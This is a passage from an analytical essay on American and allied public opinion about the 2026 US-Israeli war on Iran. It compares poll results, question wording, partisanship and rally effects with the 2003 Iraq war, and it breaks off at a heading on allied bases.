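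The State Department's legal adviser gave the longest explanation on 21 April, almost two months into the war (Just Security, *On the State Department Memorandum "Operation Epic Fury and International Law"*, 2026). The adviser argued that the bombing was part of an ongoing conflict, not the start of a new war (Lewis and Zengerle, *US legal adviser says Iran war justified by Tehran's 'aggression' over decades*, 2026).

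These claims would appeal to the public for different reasons. If Iran was about to attack, the war met the condition of imminent danger that most Americans chose in 2004. The claim that Iran had been attacking for 47 years makes the war a response to past violence, which is how many Americans seem to have thought of the war in Iraq after September 11. No published experiment appears to have compared the two claims. Smeltz and colleagues suggest that officials' inconsistent explanations may be one reason support was only modest. The April memorandum could have had little influence on support, because people had been judging the war for weeks before it appeared.

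### Approval from Congress

Americans are more insistent on approval from Congress than from the UN. In the survey by Smeltz and colleagues from 27 February to 1 March 2026, 56% said the president needed approval from Congress before using force to destroy Iran's nuclear facilities. Another 26% said approval was preferable but not necessary, and 14% said it was neither. CBS News interviewed 2,264 adults, finishing just before the strikes, and also reported that people overwhelmingly thought Congress would need to approve military action.

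The answers in the survey by Smeltz and colleagues did not change significantly after the bombing started. In July 2025, 52% of Americans had already said that Congress was too weak compared with the president in deciding foreign policy.

Despite this majority, the president attacked without a vote. One reason is that the people who demanded one were mostly not his supporters. Among Democrats, 79% said he needed approval from Congress, as did 59% of independents but only 34% of Republicans. Most Democrats opposed airstrikes anyway, so he lost little further support among them by ignoring Congress.

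People who call congressional approval necessary may also support a strike that lacks it. Among Republicans, 81% supported airstrikes on Iran's nuclear facilities, so at least 15% of Republicans both supported airstrikes and considered a vote in Congress necessary. They may have assumed that Congress would agree, because the question about airstrikes did not say whether it had. But after a strike without a vote, people who like the result have to decide how much the missing vote matters, and they may have used "necessary" to mean something closer to "proper".

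Experiments suggest that approval from Congress would not have gained the president much. Half of Mikulaschek's respondents read that both parties in Congress supported the intervention, and this raised support by only three or four points. It did not significantly reduce the share who would blame the government if the war went badly. Unanimous approval from the Security Council had a larger effect on both. Mikulaschek compared respondents who read that Congress was supportive with others who read nothing about Congress, and Anderson and Reiss asked only about force that Congress had approved, so neither study shows the effect of a vote against a strike. Such a vote might lower public support by more than approval raises it, so a president who expects to lose has a good reason not to ask Congress.

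Timing also favours the president. Under the War Powers Resolution, a 1973 law, a president who sends forces into combat has 60 days after reporting to Congress to get its approval or stop. For Iran, that deadline was 1 May. By the time the deadline arrives, members of Congress are deciding whether to end a war that American forces are already fighting. To force the president to stop, they would normally have to pass a law that he can veto, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Attempts to pass new limits on the president's war powers had failed before the Iran war began.

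Many members of Congress would prefer not to vote on going to war. Mikulaschek cites the argument that they gain little at elections by being right about a war and risk a lot by being wrong. The political scientist Sarah Maxey, writing for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, finds that the public was more willing to defer to the president at the start of the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, and that this deference allowed institutional changes that have been hard to reverse. In her view, leaders' misuse or bypassing of public consent, rather than public opinion itself, is the main problem for American democracy.

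Public opinion and Congress stood in the way of a strike on Syria in 2013, after its government had killed more than 1,000 civilians with chemical weapons. About a third of Americans supported military action. As Chu recounts, President Obama believed he could act without Congress but asked for its backing after Britain's parliament voted against taking part. Congress did not support him, and he accepted an agreement with Russia to remove the weapons instead. The public opposed a strike before Congress took a position, so Congress probably did not cause that opposition. But because Obama asked before striking, his opponents could stop the operation by withholding their support, whereas opponents of the Iran war had to find the votes to end it.

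## How support changes once strikes begin: Iraq in 2003 and Iran in 2025 and 2026

A president who attacks without asking Congress may hope that the attack itself will win people over. Support for a leader or an operation often rises briefly when a war or crisis begins, which political scientists call a rally effect. Ramsay and Gallagher give three American examples: approval rose by 26 points for President Carter after the seizure of the US embassy in Tehran in 1979, by about 30 for George H. W. Bush after the quick victory over Iraq in 1991, and by 39 for George W. Bush after the September 11 attacks. In all three cases somebody else had attacked first, so they are weak evidence about preventive strikes. Support did rise when the United States invaded Iraq in 2003, but not when the United States and Israel attacked Iran in 2026.

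### Iraq: conditions that many people dropped

According to Pew Research Center's *A Look Back at How Fear and False Beliefs Bolstered U.S. Public* (2023), 73% of Americans favoured military action to remove Saddam Hussein in early 2002, and 56% favoured it even if US forces suffered thousands of casualties. In the months before the invasion, support ranged from 55% to 68%.

Many of these supporters attached conditions. In the June 2002 poll, 65% would invade only with UN approval and allied support, 20% would invade alone, and 13% would not invade at all. *Misperceptions, the Media, and the Iraq War* (Kull, Ramsay and Lewis, 2003) also cites a CBS News poll from late February 2003, less than a month before the invasion. In that poll, 64% wanted to wait for UN approval and 62% wanted to give the weapons inspectors more time. Only 31% agreed that Iraq was such a clear danger that the United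 States needed to act at once.

The United States invaded Iraq on 19 March without a new Security Council vote, and in May, 74% of Americans supported the use of force. If both polls are about right, at least 38% of the public had wanted to wait for the UN but then supported the war anyway.

The size of the rally depends on which earlier question one compares with the 74%. In Pew's last survey before the invasion, 71% of men and 61% of women favoured force, or about 66% overall, so support rose by about eight points. The rise is 43 points if measured from the 31% who wanted to act immediately. People could say yes to the plain question while assuming that the UN would agree, and most of those who did still supported the war once it began without that agreement.

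False beliefs made it easier to support the war. In January 2003, Kull and his co-authors asked people whether they would agree with a decision to go to war if the Security Council refused to endorse it. Among those who thought they had seen conclusive evidence that Iraq played an important part in the September 11 attacks, 56% would agree, compared with 42% of those who believed Iraq was involved but had seen no such evidence, and 9% of those who were not convinced. Most people in nearly every country polled opposed the war, but shortly after the invasion began, 31% of Americans thought that most people in the world favoured it, and another 31% thought that world opinion was evenly balanced.

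In the summer of 2003, 60% of Americans held at least one of three beliefs: that US forces had found weapons of mass destruction in Iraq, that they had found clear evidence of close cooperation with al Qaeda, or that world opinion had favoured the war. People who held none of these beliefs mostly opposed the decision to invade. The beliefs may have led people to support the war, but some people probably supported it first and then came to believe things that made it look justified.

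### How support for the Iraq war declined

The share of Americans who thought the United States had made the right decision in going to war in Iraq fell from 68% in May 2003 to 57% in November, as searches found no weapons of mass destruction. The failure to find them is an obvious cause of the decline, but it cannot have been decisive for most supporters, because 73% of the public knew about it by September and a majority still called the war right two months later.

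The fighting was also getting worse. The share who thought the war was going well fell from more than 90% in the first weeks to about 60% by late summer. It dropped below half in May 2004, after a mob killed four American contractors and photographs showed US soldiers abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib. Polls cannot show how much the weapons search and the insurgency each affected support, because they unfolded at the same time.

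Support for the Iraq war did not recover when conditions improved. In 2007, President Bush sent more than 20,000 extra troops and violence fell. Between February and November, the share of Americans who thought the war was going well rose by 18 points to 48%, but 54% still wanted to bring the troops home as soon as possible, almost the same as in February. Fifteen years after the invasion, Pew Research Center (2018) found that 43% considered the war the right decision and 48% the wrong one. In a March 2023 Axios/Ipsos poll, 36% thought the United States had been right to invade (Air Force Times, 2023).

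### Iran: a forced choice in 2012 and a limited strike in 2025

Pollsters asked Americans about bombing Iran for years before it happened, and the answers varied a great deal with the question. Pew Research Center's *Public Takes Strong Stance Against Iran's Nuclear Program* (2012) asked 1,501 adults whether it was more important to prevent Iran from developing nuclear weapons, even if that meant military action, or to avoid a military conflict, even if Iran then developed the weapons. Respondents chose prevention by 58% to 30%.

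The American Conservative's *U.S. Public Support for Attacking Iran Much Weaker Than It Appears* objected that both choices in Pew's question rest on doubtful assumptions. The first implies that bombing would prevent an Iranian bomb, when it might only delay one and make Iran more determined to build it. The second implies that Iran would get the bomb if nobody attacked, although it had not decided to build one. The objection is sound if one reads the 58% as support for an attack. The question better measures which of two bad outcomes people would rather risk. When Pew asked in the same survey what the United States should do if Israel attacked Iran's nuclear programme, 39% wanted it to support Israel and 51% wanted it to stay neutral.

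Other polls from the following month, whose wordings Jewish Journal collected, show that support varied with what the question assumed. Support for US military action was 56% when Reuters/Ipsos asked people to suppose there was evidence that Iran was building nuclear weapons, and 51% when CBS News described the purpose as preventing such weapons but did not mention evidence. ABC News and The Washington Post offered the alternative of waiting to see whether sanctions worked, even if Iran's programme advanced in the meantime. Jewish Journal reports that 26% then supported attacking and 64% preferred to wait. Many people who would accept an attack as a last resort evidently thought there were still other options to try.

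In June 2025 the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear facilities. This was close to a pure preventive strike, with a narrow target and no long campaign afterwards. According to CBS News, opinion divided by party and most Republicans approved. The strikes produced no visible rally for the president. His average approval rating, which had been falling since his inauguration, levelled off at around 44% for a few months and then began to fall again. The strikes may have slowed the decline, but many other things affect a president's rating.

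The strikes did not persuade most people that the danger was gone. The following month, 48% of Americans still called Iran a major threat to US security. In a Fox News poll at the start of the 2026 war, 30% considered the 2025 operation mostly a success, 31% mostly a failure, and 37% thought it was too soon to say. The new war had probably influenced these answers, since bombing the nuclear programme again within nine months invites doubts about whether the first strikes worked.

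### What the 2026 questions assumed

Just before the second attack, YouGov (2026) found that 27% of Americans supported using military force to attack Iran and 49% opposed it. Within days, support in other polls ranged from 27% to 50%. The Jerusalem Post (2026) reports the lowest figure, from a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 27% approved of the strikes, 43% disapproved and 29% were not sure. *Majority of Americans oppose military action in Iran, new poll finds* (Loffman, 2026) reports 44% support and 56% opposition in a survey by NPR, PBS News and Marist. Napolitan News Service (2026) published a series of polls by RMG Research. McLaughlin & Associates' *National Survey Results* (2026) reports much higher support, from questions that included arguments for the war.

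The last column of the table leaves out people who did not take a side. For instance, if 27% were in favour and 43% were against, the column shows 39%, which is 27 out of 70.

| Poll | What it asked about | For | Against | For, among those taking a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economist/YouGov, 20–23 February | Using military force to attack Iran | 27% | 49% | 36% |
| Chicago Council/Ipsos, 27 February–1 March | Airstrikes against Iran's nuclear facilities | 49% | 45% | 52% |
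| Reuters/Ipsos, 28 February–1 March | The US strikes on Iran | 27% | 43% | 39% |
| CNN, 28 February–1 March | The US decision to take military action in Iran | 41% | 59% | 41% |
| RMG Research, 28 February–1 March | The attack on Iran | 40% | 47% | 46% |
| Fox News, 28 February–2 March | The current US military action | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Washington Post, 1 March | Airstrikes against Iran | 39% | 52% | 43% |
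| NPR/PBS News/Marist, 2–4 March | US military action in Iran | 44% | 56% | 44% |
| McLaughlin, 4–9 March | Whether the United States must "finish the job" | 59% | 31% | 66% |

Much of the 17-point gap between Marist's 44% support and Reuters/Ipsos's 27% comes from people without a settled view. Among people who took a side, the gap is only five points. Almost a third of the Reuters/Ipsos respondents were unsure, whereas Marist's two answers add up to 100%, so nearly everyone in its results chose one. Both polls suggest that supporters were a minority, but neither figure is the "true" level of support.

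The wording still matters after this adjustment, particularly when a question names a limited target, as the Chicago Council's did. The campaign also killed Iran's supreme leader and struck government and military sites across the country, so a person could favour the airstrikes in the Council's question but oppose the war. Just before the attack, CBS News likewise found the country split over military action "specifically" to stop Iran from making nuclear weapons. CNN asked about the American "decision", which draws attention to whoever made it. YouGov's prewar question gave no target or reason for attacking, so respondents had to imagine both.

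The McLaughlin questions rest on many more assumptions. Before asking 1,000 voters whether the United States had to finish the job "once and for all", the interviewers told them that Iran had consistently threatened American safety and was pursuing a nuclear programme to destroy Israel and cause mass destruction in the United States. They added that the United States might otherwise have to fight again in a few months or years. To agree, respondents therefore only had to accept the conclusion of an argument to which they had heard no reply. Respondents backed a similar statement by 57% to 33% after hearing a list of Americans whom Iran had killed or taken hostage over 47 years.

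These results do show how people respond when they hear only the case for war. Even 36% of people who identified as Democrats agreed that the military action was necessary and warranted. In a real debate they would also hear from opponents. Change Research's *Voters Question U.S. Military Action in Iran* (2026) found that 3% of Democrats supported the action when asked the same week without the preamble.

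### The rally that did not happen

The best way to look for a rally is to follow one question over time. Support in Marist's polls had been fairly steady since January, before the war. RMG Research asked voters eight times between 28 February and 24 March whether they favoured "the attack on Iran", and support stayed between 39% and 43%. Opposition rose from 47% to between 50% and 55% in the later polls, while the undecided share shrank. People who had no opinion when the bombing started seem mostly to have turned against it.

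Approval in Ipsos polls rose from 27% in the first two days to 38% by the middle of March. Opposition also grew as undecided people took sides, so the rise in approval is not clear evidence of a rally. In the polls that Ramsay and Gallagher reviewed, opposition was never below 49% after the first days, so at most 13% of the mid-March sample can have been unsure, down from 29%. By the end of March, approval had slipped to 35%.

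President Trump's approval rating did not rise either. It averaged 41% just before the war and 39% on 7 April, when the two sides announced a ceasefire. In mid-August it was five points below its prewar level, although tariffs and immigration raids had also reduced his support.

One possible explanation for the contrast with Iraq is that the Bush administration spent more than a year arguing for war, while the public had almost no preparation in 2026. After Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the case for war to the UN in February 2003, 39% of people who opposed using force thought he had explained clearly why it might be necessary. In 2026, Change Research found that 35% of voters thought the administration had clearly explained what it was trying to achieve, while 58% thought it had not. When Pew asked the same question about Bush and Iraq in October 2002, 48% thought he had explained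 clearly and 45% thought he had not.

Smeltz and colleagues suggest that Americans had already made up their minds about Iran. That fits the lack of movement among people with opinions, but does not explain why those opinions were so much less favourable than those about Iraq. Party explains more of that difference.

### Party

In February 2003, 83% of Republicans and 52% of Democrats favoured war with Iraq. *Americans Broadly Disapprove of U.S. Military Action in Iran* (Shepard and Daniller, 2026) found that 71% of Republicans and 11% of Democrats thought the United States had made the right decision in using force against Iran. Both groups include independents who lean towards the party. The gap between the parties grew from 31 to 60 points, mainly because support was much lower among Democrats.

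Overall support was about 66% in the 2003 survey and 38% in the 2026 survey, a difference of 28 points. Democrats and their leaners account for roughly 20 of those points, since they made up 48% of the 2026 sample and their support was 41 points lower than in 2003. Republicans account for five or six. The 2003 question was asked before the war and the 2026 question was about a decision already made, but no plausible adjustment for that difference would remove the pattern.

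The simplest explanation for Democrats' opposition is distrust of Trump. Before the war, 79% of Democrats already disapproved of how he was handling Iran, and in Reuters/Ipsos polling during the first strikes, 87% thought he was too willing to use force. The memory of Iraq may also matter, because Democrats had supported one preventive war under a Republican president and come to regret it. Existing polls cannot separate these explanations, but a strike on Iran by a Democratic president would be a useful test.

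In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% of Republicans approved of the strikes, compared with 84% who supported military action in the Marist poll a few days later. This difference may not mean that the party rallied to its president, because about a third of Republicans in the first poll took no side and only 13% disapproved. Among those who did take a side, 81% approved, which is close to the Marist figure.

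Age and strength of party attachment made a bigger difference. Shepard and Daniller found that 85% of Republicans aged 50 and over thought the decision was right, compared with 58% of those under 50. Among people who called themselves Republicans, 79% approved of Trump's handling of the war, but only 52% of independents who leaned Republican did.

### Whether Iran posed an immediate threat

Change Research got a result similar to that of the Quinnipiac poll in which 59% of voters saw no imminent threat from Iran. It asked half of its 1,541 voters whether Iran had been an immediate threat before the United States attacked, and 53% said no and 37% said yes. In the same survey, 54% opposed the war and 41% supported it. The two questions divided voters almost identically, and mostly the same people were probably on each side.

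Such a close match does not prove that beliefs about the threat determined support. Some people may support the war and accept the president's account of the danger because they trust him. RMG Research's polls have the same ambiguity. Between the first weekend of the war and 11–12 March, the share who thought Iran had not been a threat to national security rose from 32% to 39%, and opposition to the attack rose from 47% to 55%. Napolitan News Service's question was about the period before the attack, so nothing Iran did during the war should have changed the answers. Some people probably revised their view of the earlier threat because they had come to dislike the war.

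People could also see a threat as serious without thinking it justified an attack. In the first of these polls, Napolitan News Service found that 63% of voters thought it at least somewhat likely that Iran was close to having a nuclear weapon and a missile that could reach the United States, but only 40% favoured the attack. At least 23% of voters therefore thought the main factual claim behind a preventive strike was at least somewhat likely to be true but did not support one.

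When Change Research asked the war's opponents what might change their minds, a large share said nothing would. The others most often named a prior vote in Congress and verifiable evidence of an imminent threat to the United States rather than to its allies. Rubio's argument that Iran would hit American bases after an Israeli attack would probably not have met the second condition.

Perceived imminence does not explain why the Iraq war was more popular than the Iran war. In February 2003, 31% of Americans saw a danger that required immediate action, and about twice as many favoured war. In 2026, a slightly larger share saw an immediate threat, but support for war was hardly higher than that share. The questions were worded differently, and the 2003 one mentioned the option of waiting for the UN. Still, tens of millions of people supported the Iraq war without thinking the threat was urgent,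 while few supported the Iran war on that basis. The belief that Saddam Hussein had a role in September 11 gave people a second reason to attack Iraq, and no comparable belief gave them one to attack Iran.

### Troop losses, fuel prices and a long war

The first Reuters/Ipsos poll closed before the US military announced any American deaths. In that poll, 42% of Republicans said they would be less likely to support the campaign if it led to US troops in the Middle East being killed or injured. The Marist poll began soon after an Iranian drone strike killed six soldiers in Kuwait, and it found 84% of Republicans in support. The earlier answer was a poor forecast, perhaps because "less likely to support" can include people whose support weakens but who remain in favour. Six deaths are also far fewer than the thousands in the survey experiments on Iran and North Korea.

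Most people opposed a ground invasion, which would have put many more soldiers at risk. Quinnipiac University's *U.S. Military Action Against Iran* (2026) found 74% of voters against sending ground troops. Even Republicans were divided in the Change Research survey, with 43% in favour and 48% opposed.

Fuel prices cannot explain why the war started out unpopular. Opponents outnumbered supporters in most polls on the first weekend, when oil had risen by about 10% and drivers had barely noticed. The effect of later price rises is less clear. In the first days, 45% of Americans, including 34% of Republicans, told Reuters/Ipsos that higher oil or gas prices would make them less likely to support the campaign. By 12 March, Iran had blocked the Strait of Hormuz and oil prices were up by more than 40%, yet RMG Research found support as high as before.

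They may help explain why it stayed that way. In AP-NORC's *Most say the United States’ recent military actions against Iran have gone* (2026), 67% of respondents in March rated keeping oil and gas prices from rising as an extremely or very important foreign policy goal, and 65% said the same of preventing an Iranian nuclear weapon. A war that raises fuel prices thus damages one goal to pursue another that the public values about equally. By July, Democrats and Republicans gave fuel prices about the same priority, and 40% of Americans called the cost of gas a major source of stress, up from 27% in February.

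Even before the war began, CBS News found that people who expected a short conflict tended to favour military action and that those who expected a long one opposed it. In a later CBS poll, reported in RealClearPolling's *Trump Approval Falls to Term Low as Iran War Drags On*, 40% approved of the action in mid-March, but 75% said they would approve if it lasted only days or weeks. The 75% is not a reliable prediction, because people who imagine a war that ends within weeks probably also imagine winning it, with few deaths and cheap fuel. The White House had promised that the war would last four to six weeks, but by 9 March, 71% of voters expected it to last months or longer.

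### The verdict from March to November

Later polls asked people to judge the war as a whole. The table shows the main ones, where a "favourable" answer is that the war was right, did more good than harm, or was worth fighting.

| Poll in 2026 | Question | Favourable | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, 16–22 March | Right or wrong decision | 38% | 59% |
| CBS/YouGov, 17–20 April | Right or wrong decision | 30% | 51% |
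| ABC/Washington Post, late April | Right thing or a mistake | 36% | 61% |
| Marist, 27–30 April | More good or more harm | 38% | 61% |
| Quinnipiac, released 29 July | For or against the war | 30% | 60% |
| AP-NORC, 23–27 July | Worth fighting or not | 33% | 64% |

Pew Research Center (2026) asked, in almost the same words it had used for Iraq, whether the United States had made the right or wrong decision "in using military force" in Iran. After three weeks of war, 38% said it was the right decision, already below the 43% that Pew found for Iraq in 2018. Support fell at a similar rate in both wars. Quinnipiac's figure for the Iran war fell by 10 points between early March and late July, and support for the Iraq decision fell by 11 points in the six months after May 2003. The Iran war was unpopular chiefly because support for it started much lower.

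In AP-NORC's March survey, 59% thought the military action had gone too far, 26% thought it was about right, and 13% wanted it to go further. About nine in ten Democrats thought it had gone too far, while 52% of Republicans thought it was about right. Respondents could think the action had gone too far without thinking the decision to strike was wrong. Someone who would have accepted another strike on three nuclear sites, for example, could easily object to killing Iran's leader and bombing the country for weeks.

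Confidence in success did little to raise support for the Iran war. In a May Reuters/Ipsos poll reproduced by Jewish Virtual Library, 55% thought the United States was at least somewhat likely to achieve its goals in Iran, but by then most of the public already considered the war a mistake. Americans judged what the war had actually achieved more harshly. In an April Marquette poll cited by Good Morning America, 21% thought the United States had met its goals, and CBS News (2026) found in June that most Americans suspected the war had not stopped Iran's nuclear programme. Better odds of success raised support in the survey experiments, but those respondents knew the odds and had not yet suffered any consequences of war.

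When people are asked whether the war was "worth it," they also weigh those costs. Lange's *Just one in four Americans believes the Iran war was worth its costs* (2026) reports that result from a Reuters/Ipsos poll in June, during talks to end the conflict. AP-NORC's *Most say the war with Iran is not worth fighting* (2026) found that 61% of Republicans and 10% of Democrats called the war worthwhile in July. But Republican approval of Trump's handling of Iran had dropped from 71% to 61% in a month. Fighting had resumed and killed several more Americans, and fuel was still expensive, so the poll cannot show which of these mattered most.

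In AP-NORC's next poll, released on 1 October, 69% of Americans thought the war had not been worth fighting, according to Dominican Republic Post's *Most Americans say US-Israel war on Iran not worth fighting* (2026). That was five points higher than in July, a rise only just larger than sampling error might produce. About half of Americans were very worried about affording fuel, up from 39%. In September, YouGov's *Half of Americans expect the Iran war to continue* (2026) found that half of the public expected the war to last at least another year.

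### Whether public opinion restrains leaders

Tomz, Weeks and Yarhi-Milo (2019), in *Public Opinion and Decisions About Military Force in Democracies*, tested two ways voters might influence decisions about war. Leaders might respond to public opinion while in office, or voters might choose leaders who share their views on security.

To test the first, the researchers asked members of Israel's parliament to consider a crisis and randomly varied what they read about public opinion. The politicians were more willing to use force when they read that the public favoured it, and they believed that going against the public would be very damaging politically. To test the second, the researchers asked citizens in Israel and the United States to evaluate parties or candidates with randomly varied features. Security policy influenced their choices as much as economic and religious policy, and far more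 than a candidate's gender, race or experience.

This is good evidence that public opinion puts pressure on leaders in a particular direction, but the Iran war shows that a leader can act against it. Only about a quarter of the public favoured an attack the week before the war, and no major poll found majority support when it began, except on questions that included arguments for it. Three differences between the experiment and the real decision may explain this.

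First, the Israeli politicians read about public opinion as a fact, whereas Trump dismissed unfavourable polls as "fake" in an October interview and called pollsters corrupt. A leader who does not believe the polls has no reason to respond to them. Second, opinion within a leader's own party may matter more than national opinion. Before the war, 58% of Republicans supported attacking Iran, and Trump could not run for president again, so he had less need of other voters' support. Third, leaders can expect opinion to change. Asked whether the war might hurt his party in the November elections, Trump said it could, but then argued that it should help because Iran would not have a nuclear weapon. The Iraq war had shown that people may drop their conditions for supporting a war once it starts, although in 2026 they did not.

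Opinion may have had more influence on how the United States fought. The administration relied on airstrikes and, later, a naval blockade, and in the first week the White House said ground troops were not part of the plan for the time being. Polls found that between 60% and 78% of Americans opposed sending them. But invading a country as large as Iran would be extremely difficult, so generals might have advised against it even if the public had supported it.

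Elections are the other route by which public opinion can affect policy. In 2004, 85% of voters who approved of the Iraq war chose Bush, and 87% of those who disapproved chose his opponent. Overall, 51% of voters approved of the war, and Bush won. Some of these voters probably took their view of the war from their party, so these figures overstate how many votes the war decided. The experiment by Tomz and colleagues avoids that problem because it varied a candidate's security policy independently of everything else about the candidate.

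For Iran, PressTV's *Poll shows Americans three times more likely to reject candidates supporting war* (2026) describes a YouGov survey for the Institute for Global Affairs, published around the time of the November elections. PressTV is an Iranian state broadcaster with an obvious interest in the result, and the three-to-one ratio does not show what share of voters would reject such candidates. Even a clear electoral penalty would restrain a leader only if he expected it and cared about it before ordering strikes.

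## How allied publics and governments respond

Allied governments can refuse an American president airfields, airspace and diplomatic support, even though their voters cannot punish him at the polls. The stakes of a strike differ from ally to ally. Israel feared Iran's nuclear programme at least as much as the United States did and attacked alongside it. South Korea would suffer much of the retaliation for a strike on North Korea, and the Gulf states came under Iranian missile and drone fire in 2026 in a war they had not started. Washington wanted most European governments only to provide the use of bases and some public approval. These positions can overlap, since a base that a government lends may become a target.

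### Iraq in 2003

Several allied governments joined the war in Iraq although most of their voters had opposed it. Britain sent by far the largest allied force to the invasion, and Australia and Poland sent much smaller ones. Spain's government backed the war, though about nine in ten Spaniards opposed it. Spain, Italy, Japan and South Korea sent troops after the invasion. France and Germany refused to take part, as their publics wished. In Turkey, where opposition was about as strong as in Spain, the government asked parliament to let American troops invade from Turkish territory, and the motion narrowly failed.

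British opinion moved much as American opinion did. Most Britons opposed a war without a new UN resolution, but most supported it once British troops were fighting. Spanish opinion did not shift in the same way. Spain's governing party lost the election of March 2004, three days after bombs on Madrid commuter trains killed about 190 people, and the new government withdrew Spain's troops. The war probably contributed to the defeat, but many voters were also angry that the government had blamed Basque separatists for an attack by Islamists.

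An Ipsos poll from February 2004 seems to show that much of the foreign opposition had faded within a year. Roll Call's *International Opinion Remains Split Over War's Justification* reports that interviewers reminded people in eight countries that there appeared to be little or no evidence of Iraqi weapons of mass destruction, then asked whether the United States should have stayed out of Iraq or whether "other reasons" justified the war. In France, 62% chose "other reasons," as did 58% in Italy and 55% in Britain. Spaniards split 45% to 44%, and Germany was the only country where a majority (68%) said the United States should not have gone to war.

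The French figure is surprising for a country whose government had led the opposition to the war, but the question's wording may explain it. The question implied that other justifications existed without naming any. Some respondents may also have taken "reasons" to mean motives and picked that answer because they thought the war was about oil. The poll is therefore weak evidence that the French had come to accept the war.

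### Iran and nuclear proliferation, 2006 to 2008

Few people outside Israel supported military strikes on Iran in the years after the invasion of Iraq. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Public Opinion on Global Issues* (2009) reports a December 2007 BBC poll that asked people in 26 countries what the UN Security Council should do if Iran continued to produce nuclear fuel. On average, 7% wanted it to authorise military strikes, 26% wanted economic sanctions, 42% wanted only diplomacy, and 14% wanted no pressure. In Israel, 34% chose strikes and 37% chose sanctions.

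Each respondent could pick only one response, so the 7% thought it was already time to bomb. People who would accept a strike as a last resort probably chose sanctions or diplomacy. But a lack of legal authority cannot explain the low figure, because the question described strikes approved by the Security Council.

Most Europeans also saw a nuclear-armed Iran as a danger. In 2008, the German Marshall Fund, an American foundation, surveyed twelve European countries. On average, 61% thought that Iran would be likely to attack other countries in its region if it had nuclear weapons, and 54% thought that it would be likely to threaten Europe with them. When asked what to do about Iran's nuclear programme, 21% wanted to increase diplomatic pressure and keep the option of force, while 47% wanted to increase the pressure and rule force out. So at least 33% thought that Iran would be likely to threaten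 Europe but did not choose the option that kept force available.

People were much more willing to give the Security Council a general right to use force. In polls of 17 nations and territories between 2006 and 2008, an average of 59% said it should have the right to authorise force to prevent a country from acquiring nuclear weapons, and 31% said it should not. Support was 84% in Kenya, 62% in both Israel and the United States, and 50% in France. As the American polls also show, people more readily approve a right to use force than an actual strike, since they can want the Council to have this power and hope it never uses it.

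South Koreans opposed even giving the UN Security Council this right, by 55% to 43%. The Council on Foreign Relations suggests they feared that UN action against North Korea could lead to large attacks on the South. Millions of South Koreans live within range of North Korean artillery, so they had good reason to worry. In the BBC poll, 48% of them favoured sanctions on Iran, a larger share than in the United States or Israel, so they were not especially lenient towards proliferators in general. But they do seem to have been less alarmed by proliferation, since 50% called unfriendly countries becoming nuclear powers a critical threat, compared with 72% of Israelis. Both the fear of retaliation and this lower alarm may have contributed to their opposition.

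### Israel

Most Israelis supported the 2026 war with Iran. *Israelis, Palestinians, Americans See War in Iran Differently* (Silver, Smerkovich and Armeli, 2026) reports that 75% of Israelis thought the United States had made the right decision in attacking Iran, about twice the American figure, and 73% thought the same of Israel's decision. The survey of 1,001 people ran from 5 April to 6 May, after Iran had been firing missiles and drones at Israel for weeks, so the retaliation had evidently not turned most of the country against the war.

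Most Israeli Jews thought Israel had made the right decision, whether or not they supported Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu's coalition. The share was 96% among the coalition's Jewish supporters and 77% among other Jews. In the United States, 9% of Democrats and people who leaned towards the party thought their own country had made the right decision.

Some Israelis approved of the war without expecting much from it. Among Jews who did not support the coalition, 46% thought the war would make Israel safer in the long run, and 43% thought it would make an Iranian nuclear weapon less likely. At least 31% of this group therefore called the attack right without expecting it to make Israel safer. They may have thought doing nothing would have been worse, the usual argument for a preventive war, or they may have been supporting their country while it was under attack.

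Only 19% of Arab citizens of Israel thought Israel's decision was right, compared with 87% of Jews. Both groups live in the same small country and were in danger from Iranian missiles, so neither distance from Iran nor exposure to its retaliation can explain the 68-point gap. Support depends on the threat people perceive, which is partly a matter of whom they regard as an enemy and whom they trust. Wike, Silver and colleagues (2026), in *Trump Gets Negative Reviews Internationally*, found that 79% of Israeli Jews and 13% of Israeli Arabs had confidence in President Trump's handling of world affairs.

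### European and Asian allies in 2026

Public support was far higher in Israel than in any other allied country. Wike and colleagues surveyed 42,151 people in 36 countries and territories between February and May 2026. In each country or territory, most or all of the interviews took place after the war began. The table shows their results for Israel and seven other American allies.

| Country | Approve of Trump's handling of Iran | Have confidence in Trump on world affairs | Consider the United States a reliable partner |
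|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | 73% | 66% | 87% |
| South Korea | 25% | 22% | 57% |
| Britain | 24% | 26% | 49% |
| Japan | 20% | 25% | 59% |
| France | 20% | 15% | 27% |
| Spain | 19% | 21% | 31% |
| Germany | 14% | 16% | 39% |
| Italy | 14% | 17% | 34% |

The first column doesn't quite measure support for the strikes, because someone could approve of attacking Iran but dislike how Trump handled it. Support was somewhat higher when people were asked about the attack itself, but it was still a minority view. In a survey by the Brussels pollster Polling Europe, published by Eunews, 27% of respondents across the European Union called the operation justified and 57% unjustified. Opposition was strongest in Italy (72%) and Spain (69%) and weakest in France (47%). A poll for the Spanish newspaper *El País*, cited in Millet News' *Polls show majority of Europeans oppose US, Israeli strikes on Iran*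 (2026), likewise found that about 68% of Spaniards rejected the strikes.

Support for taking part was even lower. When asked what role their country should play, 34% of Italians wanted neutrality and mediation, 13% wanted to support the United States and Israel diplomatically, and 2% wanted direct military involvement, according to Newswav's *Iran war*.

British opinion is the best documented. In Opinium's *The Iran conflict and UK public opinion* (2026), 22% supported the military action against Iran and 45% opposed it, with most of the others neutral or unsure. The most common view was that the United States had acted for the wrong reasons, and relatively few people thought the strikes were legal. YouGov's *UK public opinion on the Iran war* reports that 27% found the American reasons for attacking clear, while 61% did not. Support varied by party in Britain too. In Opinium's poll, 51%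 of people who had voted for Reform UK, a right-wing populist party, backed the action, compared with 14% of Labour voters and 9% of Green voters.

There was no rally in Britain, where one was less likely because British forces had not taken part in the first attack. Opposition in YouGov's polls rose from 49% on 2 March to 59% a week later, while support fell from 28% to 25%. As in the United States, people without an opinion seem mostly to have turned against the war. Ipsos' *Public opinion hardens against Iran war as economic concerns persist* (2026) found that 65% of Britons disapproved of the American strikes by early April, nine points more than in March.

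Opposition later fell in some countries. In another survey, published by Eunews (2026) in June, the share calling the war unjustified was down to 62% in Spain, 53% in Poland and 42% in France, though it was still 73% in Italy. More people said they did not know whether the war was justified, and the share across the European Union who considered it justified had slipped to 25%, so most Europeans who had stopped calling the war unjustified had not come to support it.

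### Who let the United States use bases

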